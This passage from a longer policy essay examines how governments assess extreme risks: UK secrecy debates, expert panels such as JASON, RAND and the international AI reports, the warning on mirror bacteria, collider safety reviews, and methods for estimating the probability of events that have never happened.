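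Some insiders agreed with them in part. Hargreaves, whose secretariat ran the process, told the committee that finding a way to add independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". Research Professional News reported that two former chief scientific advisers were among those calling for less secrecy. One of them, Mark Walport, said the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises ministers during a crisis, had shown far too little transparency early in the pandemic.

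The committee's main remedy was a "presumption of publication", under which the government would publish the content of the Official-Sensitive assessment unless doing so would create a direct national security risk. This would shift the burden from critics, who had to argue for an item's release, to officials, who would have to justify withholding it. The committee also wanted the government to publish the lessons of every exercise and check progress after one, two and five years. Under that rule, outsiders could have read the lessons of Alice and Cygnus well before 2020.

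It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer, that would audit departments' plans and have a standing council of experts. Local forums would receive all civil contingencies documents except those withheld for national security, and would still learn enough about the withheld material to prepare for the consequences. Both Houses of Parliament would debate the NSRA every year.

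Scientists in New Zealand have also called for a public report on national risks. The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson, who showed how hidden assumptions can change the order in which risks are ranked, proposed a public tool that would let citizens and specialists question those assumptions. They are concerned about value judgments as well as factual mistakes, since officials have no special expertise in deciding for everyone else how much future deaths should count.

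### Secret calculations about nuclear weapons

Secret assessments can still be careful. In 1942 physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others studied the problem and concluded that this would not happen, and the team tested a bomb in July 1945. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a classified Los Alamos report (LA-602).

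A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Using assumptions that favoured ignition, the three physicists found that, at every temperature, hot electrons would radiate away more energy than fusion released, so the reaction would die out. But they called further work on the subject "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

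Before the first nuclear test, a small, secret group of physicists took seriously the outlandish possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it wouldn't, and far larger tests have since shown they were right. But if they had been wrong, everyone on Earth would have been in danger, and almost nobody outside the project could check their work beforehand.

American weapon designers made a serious mistake eight years after LA-602. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium for the fusion reaction and had treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced extra tritium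 and much more fusion.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year. The wind and the unexpected yield both contributed to the harm. The islanders and fishermen had no chance to question the estimate.

Two cases are too few to show how often secret reviews go wrong, and nobody knows whether a wider group would have noticed the problem with lithium-7. The designers could hardly have published the calculation, since it was part of a weapon design, but they could have asked a separate team with security clearance to challenge their assumptions.

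### The arguments for keeping assessments closed

One argument for privacy is that it helps officials to be honest. An official who thinks her department's plan would collapse within a week may write something milder if she expects journalists to read it. Deborah Higgins, head of the Emergency Planning College, told the Lords that people need a safe place for exercises, where they can make mistakes without fear of failure. Hargreaves valued an assessment process "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference", and that freedom might be harder to preserve if every draft were public.

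This is a good reason to keep discussions private while they are going on. It is a weaker reason to withhold the results, because a government can publish its conclusions, evidence and remaining disagreements without saying who argued for what. Britain's pandemic planners worked in private and still failed to challenge one another.

Publishing an assessment could also show enemies where the country is weak, such as which substations have no backup and how long repairs would take. The committee accepted that secrecy has an important place, and even the local forums that complained about it did not ask to see everything. Two of them wanted to see plans for dealing with the consequences of an attack, at Official-Sensitive level.

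One witness told the committee that this argument applies to malicious risks much more than to natural ones, since a storm cannot exploit a published plan. But an account of how a storm could black out a region might also show an attacker where to strike. Officials can reduce this risk by publishing the scale and duration of a possible power cut while withholding the locations of vulnerable equipment.

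Some assessments contain information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm. A detailed study of how a person might make a virus more contagious could serve as instructions. This is probably the best reason for secrecy about new technologies, because an attacker may need only the idea. But that reason applies only to particular details. The government can say that it is preparing for an engineered pandemic, and roughly how many people such a pandemic might kill, without explaining how to engineer the virus.

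Arbuthnot said that British governments had also feared worrying people. There is little evidence to support that concern. Alexander Fekete, a risk researcher, told the committee that there was no evidence that information about risk and resilience causes panic. In 2018 Sweden published a booklet called *If Crisis or War Comes*, and Jim Kronhamn, a Swedish witness, said that people had received it well and remembered its contents.

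A booklet that tells people to store water is an imperfect test, though, because it gives them something useful to do, and a government warning about an unprecedented technological disaster might not. Sue Ion, a nuclear engineer, told the committee that the stress of evacuation after the Fukushima accident had done far more harm to health than the radiation. Her example shows that fear can be dangerous, but she concluded that governments need to build trust before an emergency.

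Officials can also argue that closure keeps responsibility clear. If one department writes an assessment and its minister signs it, Parliament knows whom to blame. A large public consultation might let the minister avoid blame, and would take time. Hargreaves told the Lords, "We cannot just open the floodgates". In evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, agreed that government should use lead departments' knowledge. He warned that these departments may think only about their own field, or be too close to the main companies in it.

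Clear ownership did not work well in the pandemic. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the Lords that the lead-department model had exposed the country to "a severe level of under planning". She said the health department's plans had fundamental flaws, and some other departments had done almost no planning for a pandemic because it was not their risk. A minister can remain responsible for an assessment that outsiders have criticised, and public criticism makes it easier to hold the minister to account for ignoring it.

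### Openness is not enough

Countries that the committee admired for their openness were not necessarily ready for COVID-19. Kronhamn described Swedish policy as open about threats, but in 2021 Sweden's own Corona Commission criticised its inadequate preparedness and slow response. Openness can still be useful, since a country can communicate well about emergencies in general but have a poor plan for one of them.

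Governments also have reasons to leave known risks alone. Spiegelhalter and Freeman pointed out that any one major risk is unlikely to occur during a government's term, so ministers have little incentive to prepare for it and may look wasteful if they do. A finance minister who spends money preparing for a disaster that may not happen for decades has less for schools and hospitals now. Publishing the risk does not change these incentives. PreventionWeb's *Uncertain but inevitable*, which summarises a report on New Zealand, notes that experts have often recognised a rare, high-impact risk as important, but the necessary protective measures have not followed.

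Publication can help if it lets somebody press for action. An opposition MP who knows that an exercise exposed a shortage of hospital beds can ask each year how many the government has added. This works only if an MP is interested and a minister has to answer, which is why the Lords wanted audits and annual debates as well as published documents.

### What the government accepted

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) said the government agreed "with the spirit" of the committee's report. Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that ministers had accepted the vast majority of its recommendations in principle and rejected two, neither of them central. In December 2022 the government published a Resilience Framework that promised a "shared understanding" of risks. Arbuthnot welcomed it as a good start but thought it "shy about our suggestion of independent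 challenge".

The government quickly changed some of its structures for handling emergencies. It appointed a head of resilience and restored a ministerial sub-committee on threats and hazards that it had disbanded shortly before the pandemic. It also replaced the Civil Contingencies Secretariat with one unit for immediate crises and a Resilience Directorate for longer-term planning, so that urgent events would not take time away from preparation.

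The British government was slower to give outsiders a formal role. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2023 that the government had created neither a chief risk officer nor an outside body to oversee resilience. He doubted that the new structure would challenge groupthink effectively.

Sixteen months later Hallett made ten recommendations, including bringing in outside challenge to guard against groupthink and publishing regular reports on preparedness. The most important, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, was to create a single independent statutory body that would consult widely and advise the government on preparing for emergencies. The four governments of the UK had responded to the report by January 2025, according to the Inquiry's *About this module*.

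By 2026 the government had partly addressed the critics' objections with a longer public register and independently chaired expert panels. It still restricts access to the NSRA, even the Official-Sensitive version that the Lords committee thought should mostly be public. Outside specialists who are not on a panel have to work from the register, without the full evidence and reasoning behind each score.

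## How outside experts are brought in

The work of an expert panel member varies widely. One specialist may spend an afternoon commenting on a scenario that officials have already chosen, while another may read secret files for weeks and write the conclusions. The table compares seven ways governments use outside experts.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts | What they can see | Who writes the conclusions | What the public can read |
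|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of Britain's NSRA | Officials | Draft assessments, as far as their clearance allows | Government departments | The register |
| Open call for evidence (UK, 2021) | Nobody, since anyone can reply | Public documents | Officials | The final strategy, and any reply whose author publishes it |
| Dutch analysts' network | Its member organisations | Varies, since two members are intelligence services | The network | The national assessment |
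| RAND's 2024 assessment (US) | RAND | Mainly published research | RAND | The full report |
| JASON science advisers (US) | Existing members | Secret material | The members | Some reports |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair appoints writers, and governments nominate advisers | Existing research | The writers and the chair | The full report |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes members, and the General Assembly appoints them | Existing research | The panel | The full report |

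### Review and consultation

Outside experts can review a draft for mistakes or point out omissions through a consultation. A physicist reviewing the Castle Bravo design might have questioned the assumption about lithium-7, and a volcanologist answering an open call could have told British officials about the risk from Iceland's volcanoes.

In July 2021 the UK government asked the public for evidence on a new resilience strategy. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) is the response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival. Officials set the questions, which included how far respondents agreed with the proposed vision and what they would add. The Cambridge researchers asked the government to name extreme risks among the strategy's priorities and to explain what would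 happen after 2030. They also suggested citizens' assemblies, because the public and the government may worry about different risks.

Officials did not have to accept the researchers' advice, but the researchers published their reply, so anyone could later compare the advice with the strategy. An NSRA reviewer who has read classified material cannot publish their advice in this way.

Someone also has to follow up on what a consultation finds. Ireland consults the public every year when it updates its national risk assessment, according to the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*. But the OECD warned that risks could still fall between departments because no Irish institution is dedicated to identifying them systematically.

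### The Dutch network

In the Netherlands, analysts from several organisations write the national assessment together as the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), which has worked for the government since 2011. RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, houses the secretariat and says continuity was one reason for creating the network. Analysts can use what they learned from one assessment in the next, whereas the experience of a panel that meets once is usually lost.

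The ANV's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the current government-wide assessment, names seven contributing organisations. Three are the applied research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute for international relations and the economic research firm SEO. The other four, RIVM, the justice ministry's research centre and both Dutch intelligence services, are part of the state. A government official, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, commissions the work. The network therefore puts some distance between the analysts and the ministries responsible for each risk, but it is only partly an outside body.

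The arrangement shows that a government can publish a national assessment that intelligence services contributed to, though the published version may not include everything they know.

The Dutch government was still citing the 2022 assessment in an answer to parliament in 2026, although the network had finished it before ChatGPT existed. The network does update its work between assessments. The ANV's *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2025) describes developments since 2022 and helps the government decide how to carry out its security strategy.

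### A study required by law

RAND's 2024 assessment stems from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The Act defines global catastrophic risk and gives examples such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Because the Act names these risks, officials could not exclude them on the grounds that they seemed too unlikely.

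RAND, which did the assessment, runs a federally funded research centre for the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres are outside government but work for it under long-term contracts. RAND's researchers chose AI as the emerging technology to assess alongside the other five threats. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

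RAND published the report in October 2024, so other specialists can check its reasoning. But its researchers, like those in government, had no record of AI catastrophes to draw on.

RAND also depends on government contracts, which might make its researchers reluctant to embarrass a department that employs them. The law at least entitles Congress to the findings, so the department cannot simply withhold an unwelcome report. But the law requires a new report only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

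### Scientists with security clearances

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, that has advised the US government since 1960. It has about 70 members, and existing members choose new ones. Government agencies pay for studies on particular questions. Members can obtain clearance for highly classified programmes, and their support contractor must maintain a secure facility and host at least four meetings a year, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

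Access to secrets lets JASON question plans that other outsiders do not know about. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that during the Vietnam War, JASON members were alarmed by war games suggesting that nuclear weapons might help the American side. Members wrote a secret study, finished in 1967, which concluded that using them would do little good militarily and could provoke nuclear attacks on American forces. The public could not read it until 2003. The study's influence is hard to judge, since the government might have decided against nuclear weapons without it.

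JASON has lost sponsors because of its independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after its members refused to admit people the agency had picked. Another Pentagon office took over the funding, but in 2019 the Pentagon ended that arrangement too, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*. Members of Congress from both parties objected, the Federation of American Scientists reported, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, agreed to pay for another year. Its $5 million contract covered three studies, including a classified one on how the plutonium in warheads ages, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

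The Pentagon later resumed its support. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, in May 2026 it was looking for an organisation to run JASON's meetings and security after 27 August, when its contract with the non-profit company MITRE was due to expire. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres because it wanted unbiased research. A group with only one sponsor might not have survived the Pentagon's withdrawal in 2019, so having several customers may protect JASON's independence as much as its right to choose members does.

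### Two international panels on AI

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The procedures for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, gave the chair the final decision on its scope, authors and wording.

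This lets governments comment without letting them veto a sentence. It also puts a great deal of trust in one person. The UK's AI Security Institute still supplies part of the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to continue this support until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments agreed to a UN panel of 40 members, with no more than two from the same country or employer and no UN staff. The panel cannot assess military uses of AI, which include some of the most obvious routes to catastrophe.

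More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations, and about one in 65 was selected. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They first met in March, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and presented a preliminary report to governments in Geneva in July.

A week after the panel published, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned its independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) said it was unclear whether governments could filter the findings, as they can when they approve the summaries of UN climate reports line by line. The United Nations says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. But governments have indirect influence, because the General Assembly can decide in 2027 whether the panel should continue.

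The two AI reports also handle disagreement differently. The UK government's 2024 notice on how the first report works, *International AI Safety Report*, says the report's writers can note dissenting views when efforts to reach consensus fail. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its findings as "a broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues objected that this smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate is to document it.

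A summary of a panel's estimates can hide disagreement among its members. Suppose 30 of 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other ten put it at 1 in 20. The average is about 1.3%, which nobody on the panel believes. Calling the risk "low but uncertain" would be more cautious, but it would also hide that a quarter of the members were seriously worried.

Governments should be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the first and members of the second. Both groups also rely on existing research, so both could repeat any errors in it.

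### The warning about mirror bacteria

Thirty-eight scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which do not exist, in the journal *Science* on 12 December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things have two possible forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

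In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Kate Adamala and her co-authors argued that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to reversed ones. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror ones. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so a mirror bacterium might find enough food to grow outside a laboratory. If it escaped, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and it might be impossible to stop it from spreading.

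The scientists thought nobody would be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. They published a 299-page technical report with the evidence and recommended that researchers not try to create one, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not want to end research on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

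Britain's risk register covers at most the next five years, so officials would put a danger at least ten years away in the lowest likelihood band, if they considered it at all. The scientists could not wait for an accident or for a ministry to invite them, because laboratories might have most of the technology by the time the risk was close enough for the register to cover.

The range of authors was important because few people could have assessed all the relevant questions alone. Some authors were trying to build synthetic cells and could judge whether a mirror cell was feasible. Immunologists could judge whether the body would recognise it, and ecologists and plant scientists whether it could survive outdoors. Some authors also had professional reasons to want the research to continue. Adamala, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

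That makes the warning more credible, but no one has tested the whole argument, because the decisive experiment would be to make the organism. Researchers can safely test parts of the argument, for example by checking whether immune cells respond to mirror proteins. The jointly signed article shows that 38 scientists agreed, but not how many others would not have signed.

The official response appears to have been mostly advisory. In 2025 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee cannot bind governments, so each country's funders and regulators still have to decide what to forbid.

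### Who gets chosen

The mirror bacteria group included people who understood the technology and people who understood what it might damage. An AI panel can easily have too many of the first kind. An engineer may know how an AI agent could break into a water company's computers but not how long the company could run its pumps by hand, which might determine whether the attack was an inconvenience or a disaster.

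Many of the people who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that build them, and others depend on those companies for grants, computing power or access to models. An assessor who excludes all of them may miss what only insiders know, as happened with low-tar cigarettes. But if these experts write the conclusions, companies could end up judging the risks of their own products.

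Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the International AI Safety Report, and its independent writers decided which comments to accept. The UN panel has members from industry, including Silvio Savarese, who has led AI research at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. These members may well know things an academic would miss, but they also have a say in the findings.

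Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel's report included no individual declarations. The report named the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund, but did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The critics said these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the website that published their article disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

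The European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish declarations and have a standing committee that can require members to withdraw from a decision. The panel would need both, because publication lets outsiders notice conflicts the committee has missed, but a committee is still needed to decide what to do about them.

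Conflicts can also involve governments. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised concerns about an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

A declaration of interests will not reveal whether a panel's members share a worldview. Suppose half of all specialists think a technology is dangerous and half do not. If an official picks 12 at random, the chance that they all agree is about 1 in 2,000. If the official instead picks one and asks for recommendations, and each new member has a 90% chance of sharing the first member's view, the chance that all 12 agree rises to 31%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people naturally recommend colleagues whose judgement they respect.

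Tucker and colleagues suspected something similar when they noted that the UN report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent panel members. The emphasis may still be right, especially since national assessments have paid so little attention to such risks. But the critics are right that readers need to know how the panel chose its priorities. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects careful judgement or just the members' shared interests.

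An open call brings in people whom officials do not know, though somebody still chooses among the applicants. Members of a red team have to look for weaknesses in an assessment even if they privately agree with it. To guard against both complacency and alarmism, officials could ask one red team to make the best case that a risk is ten times more likely than the draft claims, and another to argue that it is ten times less likely.

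Published minority views are useful when disagreement remains. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the UN panel's reports and, to encourage political support, change their wording by a two-thirds majority. Unlike footnotes, which would leave the scientists' text intact, these changes could weaken it. Dissenters should also have to give their evidence, because a footnote that merely rejects a finding gives a minister an excuse to ignore it without a good reason.

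### What officials worry about

Officials have reason to worry that outside experts will act as advocates. A centre devoted to existential risk will probably ask the government to take existential risk more seriously, as the Cambridge researchers did in 2021. But departments also have interests, and may play down a risk that would be expensive to address. One solution is to separate the assessment of a risk from policy recommendations. Neither of the international AI reports recommends particular policies, so a minister can accept the evidence without endorsing a policy. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did recommend a policy, but they published their technical case separately, so readers can judge it on its own.

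Delay is a real problem. RAND's report appeared 22 months after Congress passed the law, and AI changed a great deal in that time. The UN panel finished in three months, with a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, but it left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. A standing group can start work without spending months on recruitment. In an emergency, ministers can act first and ask for a review later.

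The risk of leaks depends on what the experts need to see. The two AI panels and RAND relied mainly on existing research, so they had few secrets to leak. JASON shows that outsiders can also handle very sensitive material over many years. Requiring clearance narrows the choice of experts, because many foreign specialists cannot get it and some academics do not want to work on research they may never publish. Assessors of frontier AI may also need access to companies' secrets, which government clearance does not provide.

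Governments usually have experts advise and ministers decide, to stop ministers from blaming a panel for their own decisions. This works better if both the advice and the minister's reply are public. Responsibility can also be unclear without outsiders. One US official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to take on more risks without more resources. An outside panel cannot provide the money, but it can make it harder for every department to claim that the risk is somebody else's responsibility.

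### Does outside advice make assessments better?

There is good evidence that outsiders can change an assessment. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ciarán Seoighe, who took part for Ireland in the first International AI Safety Report, said that Irish experts objected to how early drafts dealt with human rights and that the writers addressed this in later versions. These changes made the report more complete in one respect, but they do not show that its judgements about risk became more accurate.

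In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led. Critics thought it made reactors look too safe, and the commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the reviewers approved of the general method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

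One accident cannot prove that the estimates were wrong, but the reviewers had identified the problem before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight. Rasmussen was an outside expert too, so outside expertise alone was not enough. It helped that a second group had the authority to criticise the first and that the commission was willing to correct itself in public.

Experiments on scientific journals suggest that a single reviewer is likely to miss many flaws. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers who responded found two on average. This is a reason to use several reviewers with different training, although a medical paper is much easier to check than a forecast about a technology nobody has built yet.

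No comparable experiment seems to exist for national risk assessments, so the claim that outsiders make them more accurate rests mostly on argument and individual cases. Some of those cases are evidence against it. Britain's pandemic planners, for example, consulted experts who shared their mistaken focus on influenza. Better assessments may also make little difference to what governments do. The OECD found that officials in Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States often struggled to turn newly identified risks into practical plans.

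A government could test the value of outside review fairly cheaply. The Cabinet Office could prepare a practice assessment that contains several deliberate errors and leaves out one well-known risk, then give copies to an internal team and an outside one. It could count the errors each team found and check whether either noticed the missing risk.

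## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

Officials have no known answer against which to check the estimated probability of a disaster that has never happened, as they would when marking a practice assessment full of errors they had planted. Going a few years without the disaster does little to help them check it. To judge a figure from specialists, they have to look at how the specialists got it. Usually the specialists either calculated it from a scientific argument or asked people who know the subject for their judgement.

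### When the argument may be wrong

A calculated probability is open to model error, the possibility that the argument or calculation behind it is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A government needs the probability whether or not the argument is sound:

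P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

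An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, or because somebody miscalculates. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the physics but neglected lithium-7 in their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and his co-authors also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but assuming that one in a thousand of their arguments is flawed does not look pessimistic.

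When a report gives a probability of one in a billion, extra uncertainty should raise the estimate, because the true figure could be much higher but only slightly lower. For a middling probability, the uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. The correction hardly matters for larger risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

The result depends heavily on the least certain number in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If the reader in the example had also put that chance at one in a billion, the total would have stayed at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. This makes the resulting probability unreliable, but the formula does show that readers of a reassuring report are making a judgement about this number, often without noticing.

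### The collider reviews

Physicists had this problem in 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. RHIC smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a small lump of a hypothetical kind of matter that contains strange quarks. If strangelets existed, lasted long enough and had a negative charge, one could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of the same matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

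Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to doubt that such strangelets could exist, but they also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Arnon Dar and his co-authors used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that RHIC had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth during its planned ten years. Wit Busza and his co-authors used the survival of the Moon to set limits on the risk. In the first version of their paper, they described even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Their revised limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

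The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive. Dar's limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and Busza's weakest limit allowed for up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders, so neither limit could show by itself that the collider was safe. He stressed that a limit is not an estimate. The true risk could well have been zero, and most physicists found the theoretical arguments convincing. He objected that the reviewers had presented the limits as sufficient reassurance even without the theory.

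After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed the reassuring language and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. But the US government had authorised the experiment based partly on the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised paper.

Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. He suggested a limit far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, derived from British rules on nuclear waste. Under those rules, an annual risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million, and a catastrophe would kill about a billion times as many.

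Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others thought an experiment was acceptable if it was less dangerous than asteroids, which might have about a one in a billion chance each year of causing human extinction. Kent replied that a natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. He was more sympathetic to the argument that discoveries in physics might save lives, but said this could only make a risk worth taking, not negligible. His own limit is hard to apply in practice, because no single argument could establish that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ when the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger.

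Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the calculation by Dar's group. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Even if the chance of disaster were only one in a million when the argument is flawed, that would add three in a billion to the risk, more than the group's upper limit of two in a billion a year.

In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. People can only ever observe that their own planet has survived, so even if planets were often destroyed in this way, the few remaining observers would still see an intact world. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out not to matter.

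The review of a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, was better. The worry was that it might create a tiny black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had undermined a physicist's earlier reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore gave several arguments, each meant to work if the previous one failed. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays produce would already have stopped inside the Earth and damaged it. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous ones would have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

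If two arguments are independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments by the same people in the same field often share assumptions, as Kent pointed out about RHIC. Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC safety case needed more work. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a number that low.

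Mangano has also mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a figure follows from the theory, but nobody should be that sure the event won't happen, since people make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

Both colliders have since run for years without a catastrophe, but that record does little to settle a dispute about risks this small. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, called for reviews of such risks to include someone who plays devil's advocate against the safety case, and Ord and his co-authors recommended that separate teams repeat the calculations.

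### Asking experts for a number

AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because there is no natural record of comparable events. Officials who want a probability have to ask people for one. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' probability judgements. The structure is needed because people tend to be overconfident, and in ordinary meetings they follow whoever is most senior or talks the most.

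In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions separately. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the final answers. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, but some experts may still move towards the middle of the group's answers without being persuaded by the reasons.

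The IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, adds a conversation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its use for AI risks:

1. Each expert studies the risk model and background information, makes a first estimate alone and explains it in writing.
2. The organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of the results and the reasons.
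3. Each expert makes a second estimate, using whatever they have learned.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates and show the experts the result.

The experts do not have to agree. To reduce overconfidence, the organisers break each question into parts. An expert typically gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how likely the true value is to fall within that range.

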